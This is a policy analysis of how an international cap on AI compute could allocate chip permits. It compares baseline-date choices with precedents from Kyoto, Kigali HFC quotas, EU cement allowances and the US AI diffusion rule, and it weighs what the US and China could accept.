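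Epoch AI's estimate for Google at the end of 2025 is around 5 million. An article on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates for the other four.

| Owner | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 | Permits by mid-2024 shares | Spare (+) or missing (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.89 | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft | 0.63 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | 0.24 | 2.5 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Meta | 0.33 | 2.25 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
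| Oracle | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| All others | 1.41 | 5.75 | 7.7 | +2.0 |
| Total | 3.65 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

*Millions of H100-equivalents. The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Amazon would lose the most, paying about $5.9 billion a year for 1.2 million permits. The date would hardly affect Google and Microsoft, which grew at about the same rate as the total. Their small shortages are well within the margin of error. The mid-2024 estimates compare chips by 16-bit speed and the later estimates by 8-bit speed, which may make Google's early share look too large. Amazon's Trainium chips are missing from the first column because Epoch AI saw no public evidence then that Amazon had deployed them on a large scale. If Amazon had already installed many, its loss would be smaller.

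The last category includes losers as well as winners. CoreWeave had about 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023, not counting its older cards, and some 780,000 H100-equivalents two years later. It grew nearly 18-fold, compared with roughly 11-fold for the world at Stanford HAI's rate. By the formula above, a reference date at the end of 2023 would give CoreWeave permits for 62% of its chips and leave it 300,000 short. xAI, now part of SpaceX, would receive almost nothing, because it opened the first of its two sites near Memphis in 2024. Those sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

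The permits these companies lacked would go to owners that had grown slowly, many of them probably public institutions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which examined 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the share of governments and academia had shrunk as companies expanded. A university might receive several permits for each chip it still had. Whether that is a fault depends on the treaty's purpose, but a government that wanted to support universities could target its support better by giving them permits directly.

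If the treaty credited chips to their users, OpenAI would be in B's position. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. With world compute growing 3.3-fold a year, a reference date at the end of 2023 would leave OpenAI about 620,000 permits short, and one at the end of 2024 about 470,000 short. The second shortfall is not much smaller because most of the rise in OpenAI's share of world compute came in 2025.

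### Which countries would gain

According to Epoch AI, 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports that these figures run to June 2026 and that the other 18% is spread across all other countries.

The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the United States accounted for 78% of the compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026. If additions grew 2.5-fold a year from 2022 onward, that half-year supplied about 37% of all compute added since 2022, so the American share up to the end of 2025 must have been between 68% and 69%. Moving the reference date back from June 2026 to December 2025 would therefore lower the American share by about 3.5 percentage points. For every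 20 million permits, the United States would have to buy 700,000 more, at $3.5 billion a year.

This result depends on taking both shares from the same source. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the United States about 75% and China 15% in March 2025, but those are shares of its own set of 500 systems. Anyone who compared that 75% with the 72% from the customs data would conclude that the American share had fallen and that an earlier date would favour the United States. If a treaty relied on estimates for a past date, each government would have reason to quote the series that suited it.

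China is in C's position. Before American export controls began in October 2022, Chinese customers probably bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s, then its leading AI chip. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. If 10% to 20% is a fair guide to China's share of all AI chips before the controls, a reference date just before they began would give China 2 to 4 million of the 20 million permits. That would be roughly 1 to 3 million more than it needed, and the surplus would be worth $5 billion to $15 billion a year. Counting the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would shrink the surplus but not eliminate it.

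American companies would have to buy many of those permits, so the United States would be paying China for chips that American rules had kept China from buying. A reference date after the controls would instead fix China's share at the level to which the controls had reduced it. Neither date is neutral, so states will find this part of the choice hard to accept.

A later date could reduce China's share further. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would push China's share up.

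### How late the date should be

The closer the reference date is to the freeze, the fewer permits change hands. Holdings on a recent date are also easier to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building today, but for a past date they would have to rely on purchase records and estimates. Epoch AI's sales data cover Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers only from 2024, and in most of its ranges for a single type of chip, the high end is about twice the low end. Incomplete records helped to rule out a multi-year average at Kyoto, and the problem would be worse for chips because their early owners had no duty to report them.

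These are good reasons to use a single count on the day of the freeze, or as near to it as inspectors can manage. The main objection is that holders who anticipate the date will buy more chips before then.

Countries with few chips might want an even later date, to give them time to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing at less than 5% in 2025, and found no major publicly known AI data centre in operation in Australia or Italy. No past date would give either country a significant number of permits.

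A future date would help them only if they could build in time. The same study estimates how long a typical large project takes from approval to running chips:

| Country | Months from approval to operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates are uncertain, and the one for the Emirates does not allow for delays from the war in Iran. If governments set the reference date two years ahead, an Emirati or American project approved on the day of the announcement would be finished just in time to count, but a German one would be a year and a half late. Setting the date 42 months ahead would include the German project, but the world's stock of AI compute would be about 25 times as large by then if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

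## Preventing a rush to build before the date is fixed

If the reference date were 42 months away, every holder would have that long to buy chips just to get more permits. Kyoto's main base year, 1990, avoided this problem because it was already seven years in the past when governments adopted the Protocol in December 1997. Governments could dispute the estimates or ask for another year, as Hungary and Poland did, but they couldn't raise their limits by polluting more. The Doha clause, agreed in 2012, had the same advantage because it used average emissions in 2008–2010.

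Chip holders can build up their stock before a future baseline date, and they can do so repeatedly if the date recurs. If a treaty recalculates shares every few years from recent holdings, a company that learns to manage with fewer chips will get fewer permits next time.

### What a counted chip is worth

Suppose each chip held on the reference date brings its owner a free permit worth p. A company that buys a chip the day after must also buy a permit, so it pays p more than if it had bought the chip the day before. The date therefore acts as a subsidy of p on every chip bought in time. Companies would bring purchases forward and keep old chips that they would otherwise have scrapped.

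If the treaty reissues the permit every year, p is the value of the whole series. At the invented price of $5,000 a year and a discount rate of 10%, a series lasting n years is worth

p = 5,000/1.1 + 5,000/1.1² + … + 5,000/1.1ⁿ

That comes to about $19,000 for five years and $30,700 for ten. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the five-year subsidy would cover three fifths of its price. With ten years of permits, a company could almost break even on chips it never used.

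Chemical plants did something similar under Kyoto's credit scheme for developing countries, which paid them to destroy HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. According to Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement*, producers, most of them in China, made extra refrigerant as inefficiently as possible to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

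The subsidy shrinks if companies doubt that the treaty will happen. If they put the chance at one in five, the five-year series is worth only about $3,800 per chip. A rush would therefore speed up as the talks neared success.

Its effect also depends on how the treaty sets the total. If the cap equals whatever the census finds, each extra chip creates an extra permit, and the rush loosens the cap. If negotiators fix the total K in advance and divide it by shares, extra chips only move permits from one holder to another. A holder with h of the world's H chips receives K × h/H permits, and one more chip adds about

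(K/H) × (1 − h/H)

When the total number of permits (K) equals the total number of chips (H), a newcomer gains almost a full permit for each extra chip. A company with a quarter of the world's chips gains only three quarters of a permit, because each purchase also reduces the permits it gets for the chips it already owns. If every holder adds 20%, their shares stay the same and they have all paid for chips they may have to switch off.

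Companies can only buy as many chips as factories can make. Chip production was already the limit on expansion in 2026, so a rush lasting a few months would mostly raise prices, and chip designers such as Nvidia would collect much of the subsidy. With two or three years' notice, manufacturers could expand production, and the stock of chips would grow.

### Refrigerant makers and the Kigali Amendment

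The closest precedent for a future reference date is the limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs replaced chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but are strong greenhouse gases. In October 2016 governments agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals. Developed countries' limits depend on their average for 2011–2013, which had already passed. China and many other developing countries were given a baseline of 2020–2022, more than three years ahead, plus an amount linked to their earlier use of the older refrigerants.

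Chinese producers began preparing before the baseline years. In 2019 they added yearly capacity of 80,000 tonnes for R32, 60,000 for R125 and 30,000 for R134a, the three main HFCs, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). Some sped up construction to compete for quotas. They had seen prices rise when China introduced quotas for the previous generation of refrigerants.

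The producers then sold at a loss. Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported R32 prices of 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne against costs of about 18,000. Juhua, the producer with the most R32 capacity, sold 46% more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32% lower, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. The industry had built so much capacity that it used only about 45%.

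These losses could still be a reasonable investment. The draft quota plan for 2024 from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, *2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, set each producer's quota at its average verified output over the three years. To gain one tonne of yearly quota, a company therefore had to make an extra tonne in each of those years. At a loss of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a tonne, this cost 12,000 to 18,000 yuan in total. That was no more than the cost of producing a single tonne, and the quota would last for years.

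There is direct evidence that producers were seeking quota. A representative of Sanmei, another producer, told Securities Times that sales in 2023 would no longer affect quotas, so there was no reason to keep selling at a loss. Yonghe had already stopped making R32 because it thought its past output would earn it enough quota. The environment ministry wrote in its explanatory note, *《2024 年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, that producers had kept supplies ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) dates the start of the fall in developing countries' HFC production and consumption to 2023, the first year after the baseline period for China's group.

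The amount of extra gas the baseline caused is much less certain. The pandemic also reduced demand and pushed prices down, although that alone would not explain why Juhua sold so much more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculates that China's HFC use in 2023 was only 85% of its baseline, according to Cooling Post. That gap doesn't measure the gaming, because China would have had some room to spare even if every producer had behaved normally. The formula adds 65% of the baseline for older refrigerants to the 2020–2022 average.

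The ministry responded by sending outside auditors to check every producer's output, and it temporarily held back part of the quota to avoid a worse glut. Plants that opened after 2022 could obtain quota only through adjustments, such as transfers from other producers. Prices then rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry body, so the companies that had sold at a loss to win quota could now charge more.

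India is now in the same position. Its baseline uses average output and consumption in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change. In January 2026 the refrigerant maker SRF (2026) told investors that good sales should help "maximize our production quota". The remark shows that SRF had the quota in mind, but it doesn't show that SRF produced more because of it, since demand was also recovering.

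### Cement plants and fishing boats

From 2013, a factory's free allowances in the European Union's emissions trading system depended partly on its output the year before. A factory lost half of its free allowances if output fell below 50% of its historical level, three quarters if it fell below 25%, and all of them if it fell below 10%. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) examined how 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, behaved in 2012.

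In their example, a plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker a year now has orders for 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50% threshold and keeps allowances worth about €2.9 million. The extra production uses up €0.64 million worth of allowances, so the plant comes out ahead as long as it loses less than about €2.3 million on the unwanted clinker.

Many plants seem to have made this calculation. In countries where demand for cement had collapsed, 50 of the 117 plants should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Branger and colleagues estimate that the rule caused 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker, or 5% of EU output, with a 95% range of 2.3 to 10.2 million. Greek plants produced 56% more than they otherwise would have, and Spanish plants 28% more. Companies exported the surplus, shifted production between their own plants and put more clinker into their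 cement.

Branger and colleagues estimated normal output from each plant's history and national cement consumption, so the total depends on their model. But the plants' actual output clusters just above the thresholds, while the output the model predicts does not, and executives confirmed the practice in interviews. This is better evidence of cause than there is for the Chinese refrigerants.

Because of the thresholds, a small change in output could double a plant's allocation. A chip census that excluded clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would give a company with 15 a reason to buy two more. An allocation proportional to output has no such jumps, and Branger and colleagues calculate that it would have cut free allowances by 32%, compared with 4% under the thresholds. But plants would receive more allowances for every extra tonne they produced, every year.

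Fisheries have used past catches to divide quotas for decades. In 1962, five whaling nations divided a total catch according to their earlier catches. Fishing crews who expect such a rule have a reason to catch more before it arrives, but the evidence that they do is weaker. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that lobster fishers had invested heavily to maximise their catch, not because they were worried about quotas. On the west coast, black cod and halibut boats were already racing so hard before individual quotas that the last open seasons lasted nine and fourteen days. When crews are already racing, it is hard to tell how much more they catch because they expect a quota. The same problem would arise with AI companies, which already buy chips as fast as they can.

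### Chip buyers before export controls

Chinese companies have already rushed to buy chips before an expected rule. Nvidia began selling the H20, its weaker chip for China, in the first half of 2024, and analysts estimated that it shipped about 1 million that year for $12 billion (Fortune, 2025). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent feared that the US would restrict this chip too, and asked for another million, about a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025 (Nikkei Asia, *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*). Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* put Chinese companies' H20 orders at $16 billion or more in the first three months of 2025.

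Much less arrived, because on 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. In the quarter that began in late January, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth before the new rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia 2025). At $12,000 per chip, $4.6 billion is about 380,000 H20s, or some 57,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. H20 sales in those ten weeks were about 50% higher than in an average quarter of 2024, but that average understates the sales rate late in the year because the H20 was not on sale for all of 2024.

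Fear of the ban and demand for DeepSeek's AI model probably both contributed to the surge in orders, and the published figures don't separate them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the popular low-cost model in January, and Tencent began building it into its messaging app in February. Fortune attributes the surge to this demand. But an executive told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling H20s in advance, and demand for DeepSeek's model doesn't explain why buyers wanted a year's supply by May.

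Buyers facing an export ban feared losing access to the chips, whereas a permit date would make later purchases more expensive. In both cases, a chip is worth more if it arrives before the deadline.

Short notice limits the rush only if buyers are surprised. In October 2023 the US told Nvidia that new export rules applied immediately, which put more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024 at risk, according to Fortune (2023). By 2025 the buyers had learned from this and started preparing months earlier.

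### Comparing the remedies

**A past date** removes the incentive to build early. The United States used one for its limits on HFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* records that Congress passed the law in December 2020. EPA based allowances on each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, figures that companies could no longer change. It also required these companies to have produced or imported HFCs in 2020, so those that had left the business got no allowances. EPA gave some allowances to new entrants.

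An old baseline date would cause much bigger problems for chips. Records are poor, and companies that started late would have to pay older rivals for permits even if they had never tried to inflate their count.

**A date announced once it has passed** keeps those drawbacks small if the gap is short. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a date one month before the announcement and freeze leaves out about 7% of the chips, and a date three months before leaves out about 20%. But treaty talks go on in public for months or years, so companies could guess the date and start buying chips before it. The governments choosing the date would also know it before everyone else, and could tip off their own companies.

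Negotiators could avoid the guessing by declaring on the first day of talks that later purchases won't count toward the baseline. This works well if the talks are quick, but if they take two years, the treaty ends up with a two-year-old baseline date and all the problems of an old date.

**A multi-year average** protects less well if some of its years are still to come. Under China's quota formula, an extra tonne in one baseline year brought only a third of a tonne of quota. But in the earlier chip example, the treaty scales the three-year average of 3.33 million up to the current total of 5.8 million, so an extra chip bought just before the last count brings about 0.58 of a permit. A chip bought before the first count appears in all three and brings about 1.74. Holders would have more reason to buy early, much as Chinese refrigerant makers expanded early, in 2019. An average that uses only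 past years avoids this, but it needs several years of records.

**A limit on how much growth counts** lets the census use recent holdings while ignoring sudden jumps. For instance, the treaty could count each holder's stock at the end of year 3, but only up to 2.15 times its year-2 stock, the factor by which the total grew in the example.

| Holder | Year 2 | Year 3 | Most that can count, same ceiling for all | Most that can count, own earlier growth rate |
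|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 2,200 | 3,222 | 2,250 |
| B | 800 | 3,000 | 1,719 | 3,200 |
| C | 400 | 600 | 859 | 533 |

*Thousands of H100-equivalents.*

The uniform ceiling would be a mistake. A could buy another million chips and have them all counted, while B would lose credit for 1.28 million chips it had bought for ordinary reasons. If A and C bought the more than a million chips needed to reach their ceilings, all three would receive exactly the permits that a year-2 date would have given them.

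In the last column, each holder gets credit for growth only up to its rate between years 1 and 2. A and B keep credit for everything they own and have little room for a rush, while C loses credit for about 67,000 chips. This is the better design, but it needs reliable counts for two earlier years. A company founded in year 2 has no earlier growth rate, so the treaty would need a separate rule for newcomers, and established companies might then set up new subsidiaries to use it.

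Governments can also limit building directly. China stopped companies from adding capacity for five common HFCs on 1 January 2022, two years before the amendment required a freeze, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. By then two of the three baseline years had passed and the plants had plenty of idle capacity, so the measure could do little to stop them from producing more to get a larger quota. In January 2026, RTÉ reported, Beijing asked some technology companies to pause orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, partly to prevent stockpiling before it decided whether to allow the purchases. A similar pause during treaty talks would prevent a rush, but governments would have to agree to a temporary cap before agreeing on the permanent one.

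For chips, the most practical combination is probably a baseline date one to three months before its announcement and a ceiling based on each holder's own earlier growth. The recent date keeps transfers between holders small, and the ceiling limits the gain for anyone who guesses the date. Where earlier holdings can't be established, purchase contracts signed before the talks began could be evidence that an unusually large increase was already planned.

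### Overstating before the date and understating after it

Holders can also gain by misreporting their chips, without buying any. At the census they gain by overstating how many they have, but once the cap applies and each chip needs a permit, they gain by hiding new ones. If a permit costs $5,000 a year, claiming 10,000 nonexistent chips at the census would be worth $50 million a year, and hiding 10,000 real ones afterwards would save the same amount.

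Overstating is easier to catch than hiding, because the company has to produce evidence for its claim. China's ministry could check refrigerant output this way before it issued quotas. Chip inspectors could ask to see the hardware and compare its serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. To find hidden chips, they would have to search places where the owner denies having any.

Comparing the world total of declared chips with factory sales isn't enough, since false claims and hidden chips can cancel out. If some companies invent 500,000 chips and others hide 500,000, the totals still match, but the first group has spare permits to sell while the second runs chips outside the cap. Inspectors would catch this more often if each permit initially referred to particular serial numbers and the owner had to show those chips again at later inspections or prove that it had destroyed or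 sold them.

Free permits can encourage commercial owners to declare chips at the census, but they may not persuade a government to reveal a military data centre. A government that hid a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would give up $50 million a year in permits, which is a small price if it wants to keep the site secret.

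## Getting states to accept a baseline

A government can stay out of a treaty if it expects the baseline to be too burdensome. The best defence of hot air is that the spare allowances may have persuaded Russia to join the Kyoto Protocol, which could not have become binding on anyone without Russia.

### How Russia became decisive

The Protocol had to meet two conditions before it took effect. At least 55 parties to the climate convention had to ratify it, and the industrialised countries among them had to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Enough countries had ratified by May 2002 to meet the first condition. The second depended on a few large emitters:

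| Party | Share of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| All others | 13.8% |

As long as the United States took part, Russia was not needed, since the countries other than Russia together accounted for 82.6%. In 2000 Paltsev concluded that Russia and Ukraine had a reason not to ratify if the EU succeeded in restricting trade, but that they could not make a credible threat on their own. That changed when the United States withdrew in 2001, because the remaining countries accounted for 63.9% with Russia and only 46.5% without it.

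Ukraine never had this power because the rule counted only emissions that countries had reported by the time governments adopted the Protocol, and Ukraine had not yet reported its own. Its share was therefore zero, and its large surplus did not help bring the treaty into force.

Russia did not yet have a veto when governments settled the targets in December 1997. A cautious negotiator might have foreseen that it would get one, because that July the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries. But the surplus's more immediate use was to make the treaty cheaper for the countries that would have to buy allowances. Paltsev cites US Department of Energy projections in which those countries had to cut 836 million tonnes of carbon in 2010, while eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had 318 million tonnes to sell, enough to cover 38% of the cut.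 The surplus had a poor record of keeping buyers in the treaty, since the United States left anyway and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011.

### Why Russia ratified in 2004

Russia first used its new position to get more allowances. In 2001 governments raised the credit it could claim for managing its forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The increase was worth about 280 million allowances over the five years, a small amount compared with the 5.4 billion spare allowances Russia turned out to have.

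There is little direct evidence that the 1990 surplus secured Russia's ratification. Aldrich and Koerner state that Russia based its decision on the choice of base year, but they support this with a single citation and do not describe how the government decided. The dates suggest that a change in trade policy was the cause instead. Russian officials had known about the surplus since 1997, and it lost much of its likely value when the largest buyer withdrew. In May 2004, the EU and Russia agreed on terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that the EU's concessions would help to speed up ratification. His government approved the Protocol in September, parliament ratified it in October, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

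The surplus probably still mattered, because it weakened the case against ratifying. Putin wanted to double Russia's output within ten years, which takes growth of about 7% a year, and his economic adviser Andrei Illarionov argued that an emissions limit would make this impossible. His worry had some basis, because even 5.3% annual growth used up the surplus in Paltsev's model. If Russia's limit had been close to its actual emissions, his objection would have been much harder to answer, and the EU would probably have had to offer more than trade terms.

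So the surplus may have been necessary but not sufficient for Russia to ratify. It also seems to have worked more as insurance against growth than as a source of income. Russia stayed out of the market. If it had ratified for the revenue, it would presumably have prepared the rules for selling while buyers were still paying €10. A treaty that let Russia emit up to its 1990 level but not sell its unused allowances would have given it the same insurance.

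The benefits of Russia's ratification were also limited. Russia's own limit did not lead it to cut emissions. Ratification did make the limits on Japan, the EU and others legally binding. However, the EU had already passed the law for its own emissions trading system, which started six weeks before the Protocol took effect.

### Russia's refusal of a second target

A country that joins in return for surplus allowances may leave when the surplus runs out. Russia did refuse a target for 2013–2020, but it still held more than 5 billion unused allowances.

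Russia had made clear by 2011 that it would refuse a second period, before the Doha meeting at the end of 2012 limited the carry-over of surplus allowances and adopted the clause against new hot air. It therefore didn't leave because other governments took its surplus away. Its stated reason was that a second period without the United States and the large developing countries would achieve little. Japan gave much the same reason for refusing, although it had bought allowances and had no hot air to lose. These refusals can't show that a surplus makes a country less committed to a treaty, but Russia's surplus of 5 billion allowances didn't keep it in once nobody wanted to buy them.

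Taking a surplus away disrupted later negotiations, in addition to prompting threats to leave over the Doha clause. In June 2013 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus held up one of the climate convention's two standing committees for a whole two-week session to protest how the chair had pushed through the Doha agreement.

Russia later joined the Paris Agreement with an emissions target above what it was already emitting. The target gave Russia room to grow but no stock of old allowances to sell, which again suggests that room to grow was what it needed. The comparison is imperfect because the Paris Agreement doesn't make national targets legally binding, so joining it commits a country to less.

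### What China and the United States could accept

The United States and China would both have to agree to a compute cap. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, so that China has something to gain from a mutual limit.

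The first part of this argument rules out more baselines than it may seem to. Suppose a treaty caps the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, and the United States holds 72% of them and China 10%, their shares of the computing power added since 2022. Neither government has proposed a rule for sharing out chips, but it is easy to calculate what each rule would give them:

| Rule | United States | China | European Union | India | Cost to the United States |
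|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 14.4 | 2.0 | under 1.0 | – | 0 |
| Economic output, market exchange rates | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | $46 bn |
| Economic output, purchasing power | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | $57 bn |
| Population | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | $68 bn |
| Equal shares for 193 states | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | $71 bn |

*Permits in millions, using approximate population and output for 2025. The last column is the yearly cost of buying back enough permits to run every American chip, at the invented price of $5,000.*

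China would receive at least as much as the United States under only three of the five rules: population, output measured by purchasing power, and equal shares. Each of the three would make American companies pay at least $57 billion a year to keep running chips they already own. If China won't accept second place and the United States won't accept a bill of that size, none of the five rules will be acceptable to both.

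A baseline of **current holdings** would suit the United States. The strongest argument for it is that nobody has to switch off a chip or pay for one a second time, and inspectors can check the count. The weakness is that American export controls helped determine each country's share. If the United States carried out the threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend by withholding chips, it would make this problem worse, because China's count would fall further during the talks.

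**An earlier date** would suit China, especially one just before the export controls. China's best argument is that those were the last shares set by the market. The United States could reply that the market for AI chips was small then, and that most of today's American stock came from later investments that companies made at their own risk.

**Population** would suit India even better than it would suit China. People have an equal claim to the benefits of AI wherever they live, and companies could not raise a country's allocation by buying hardware early. But the permits would go to governments rather than people, and most would go to countries with few data centres. Those governments would begin with a large surplus to sell.

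**Economic output**, measured at market exchange rates, would suit the EU. It reflects how much computing a country's businesses could use, and it shifts fewer permits than population does. Governments would fight over which exchange rate to use, because that decides whether the United States or China gets the largest share. If the treaty updated the shares regularly, a country that grew richer by using AI would also earn the right to more chips.

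**Equal shares** follow the principle that states are legally equal, which also gives them one vote each in the UN General Assembly. They would suit small states most. They are hard to defend as a way of dividing hardware, because Malta would get as many permits as India.

**Room for latecomers** could be added to any of these rules, for instance by reserving some permits for countries with few chips. Kyoto went further and set no limits for developing countries. The argument for a reserve is that a cap based on holdings would otherwise turn a head start of a few years into a permanent advantage. China may support such a reserve to win allies. Hsiao reports that in September President Xi Jinping offered developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI.

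The same conflict would arise over robots, with the sides reversed. Plan A, a scenario for slowing AI development that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would cap robots as well as chips. China has more than two fifths of the world's industrial robots. A per-person limit would cut its lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on current numbers. Neither rule is an obvious compromise, and each government would defend for one technology the principle it rejected for the other. A treaty that used current holdings for both would at least leave each country with a lead in one technology, although nobody knows whether they would value the two leads equally.

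### Ways to narrow the gap

A treaty could base each country's share on current holdings at first, then move to another rule in stages. If shares moved in equal annual steps over ten years to match economic output at purchasing power parity, the American share would fall from 72% to about 15% and the Chinese share would rise from 10% to about 20%. China would overtake the United States only in the tenth year. AI is advancing so fast that the Chinese government might think the first nine years mattered most.

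Goldstein and Salib's claim is about China accepting second place permanently. If a treaty's shares expired after, say, three years, China would be accepting it only for that long. But both sides would then have to bargain again, and each would have a reason to build up its holdings before the next count.

The treaty could also give China more permits than it has chips, much as Kyoto gave Russia more allowances than it had emissions. Doubling China's allocation from 2 to 4 million would loosen a 20-million cap by only 10%, whereas hot air made up about 19% of all the allowances issued for 2008–2012. If China could sell the extra permits, they would be worth $10 billion a year, and the likely buyers would be American companies. Limiting the permits to China's own chips would prevent this windfall, but they would then be worth little to China while export controls kept it from getting enough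 chips to use them. China would probably want to negotiate the permits and the export controls together.

The rule for entry into force would affect what concessions each side could demand. If the treaty copied Kyoto and required ratification by states with 55% of the world's AI chips, the United States could block it or meet the threshold alone, and China could do neither. The treaty could instead require both countries to ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect because some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But two ratifications would be much easier to get than 44, and a compute cap would hardly be worth having if either country stayed out.

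### The American attempt to ration chips by country

The United States has already tried to allot AI chips to most of the world. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the most powerful models. The rule needed no other government's consent, since American law governs the sale of nearly all leading AI chips. It sorted countries into three groups:

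| Group | Examples | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Yemen | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027 |
| Countries under an arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | In practice none |

Purchases of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents did not count towards a country's cap, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that a government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States.

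The rule combined two methods of allocation. It gave equal shares to the middle group and came close to grandfathering for the big American cloud companies, which had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and its allies combined. CSIS notes that their actual shares were already above those levels, according to industry estimates. The companies could expand abroad only as fast as they expanded at home.

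Equal caps allowed countries very unequal amounts of compute per person. India's cap came to 34 H100-equivalents per million people and Estonia's to more than 36,000. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the cap would cover a great deal of commercial use in most countries, but that India would soon reach it and should have had a higher one.

Most of the other caps would have gone largely unused. The middle group had roughly 120 members, so their caps added up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, perhaps three quarters of the world's stock when the rule appeared. This did no harm because countries could not sell their unused share. If a treaty made the same caps tradable, it would create millions of spare permits on the first day, even without the kind of economic collapse that produced Kyoto's hot air.

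A fixed cap also becomes a smaller share of the world's stock as that stock grows. The cap equalled about 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cap would equal 0.04% of it by the end of 2027. CSIS describes the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the leaders.

Governments and companies objected. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and CSIS expected NATO members Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted. CSIS named Malaysia as the biggest loser. Its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips, but the full number of H100s allowed under the cap would draw only about 70 megawatts. Oracle had planned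 to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have broken a rule barring any American cloud company from placing more than 7% of its computing power in a single middle-group country.

According to CSIS, countries in the middle group had reason to object to the insult of a cap as well as its size. Few had any prospect of leading in AI, but they were now being told "you are not allowed to try". They might in time build on Chinese or open-source technology instead. But some governments in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to gain, because they had previously needed a licence for every chip. Yemen and Switzerland received the same allocation, but for Switzerland it was a new restriction. How a government judges an allocation seems to depend heavily on what it could do before.

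The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. American chip and cloud companies had lobbied hard against the rule because they feared losing foreign sales.

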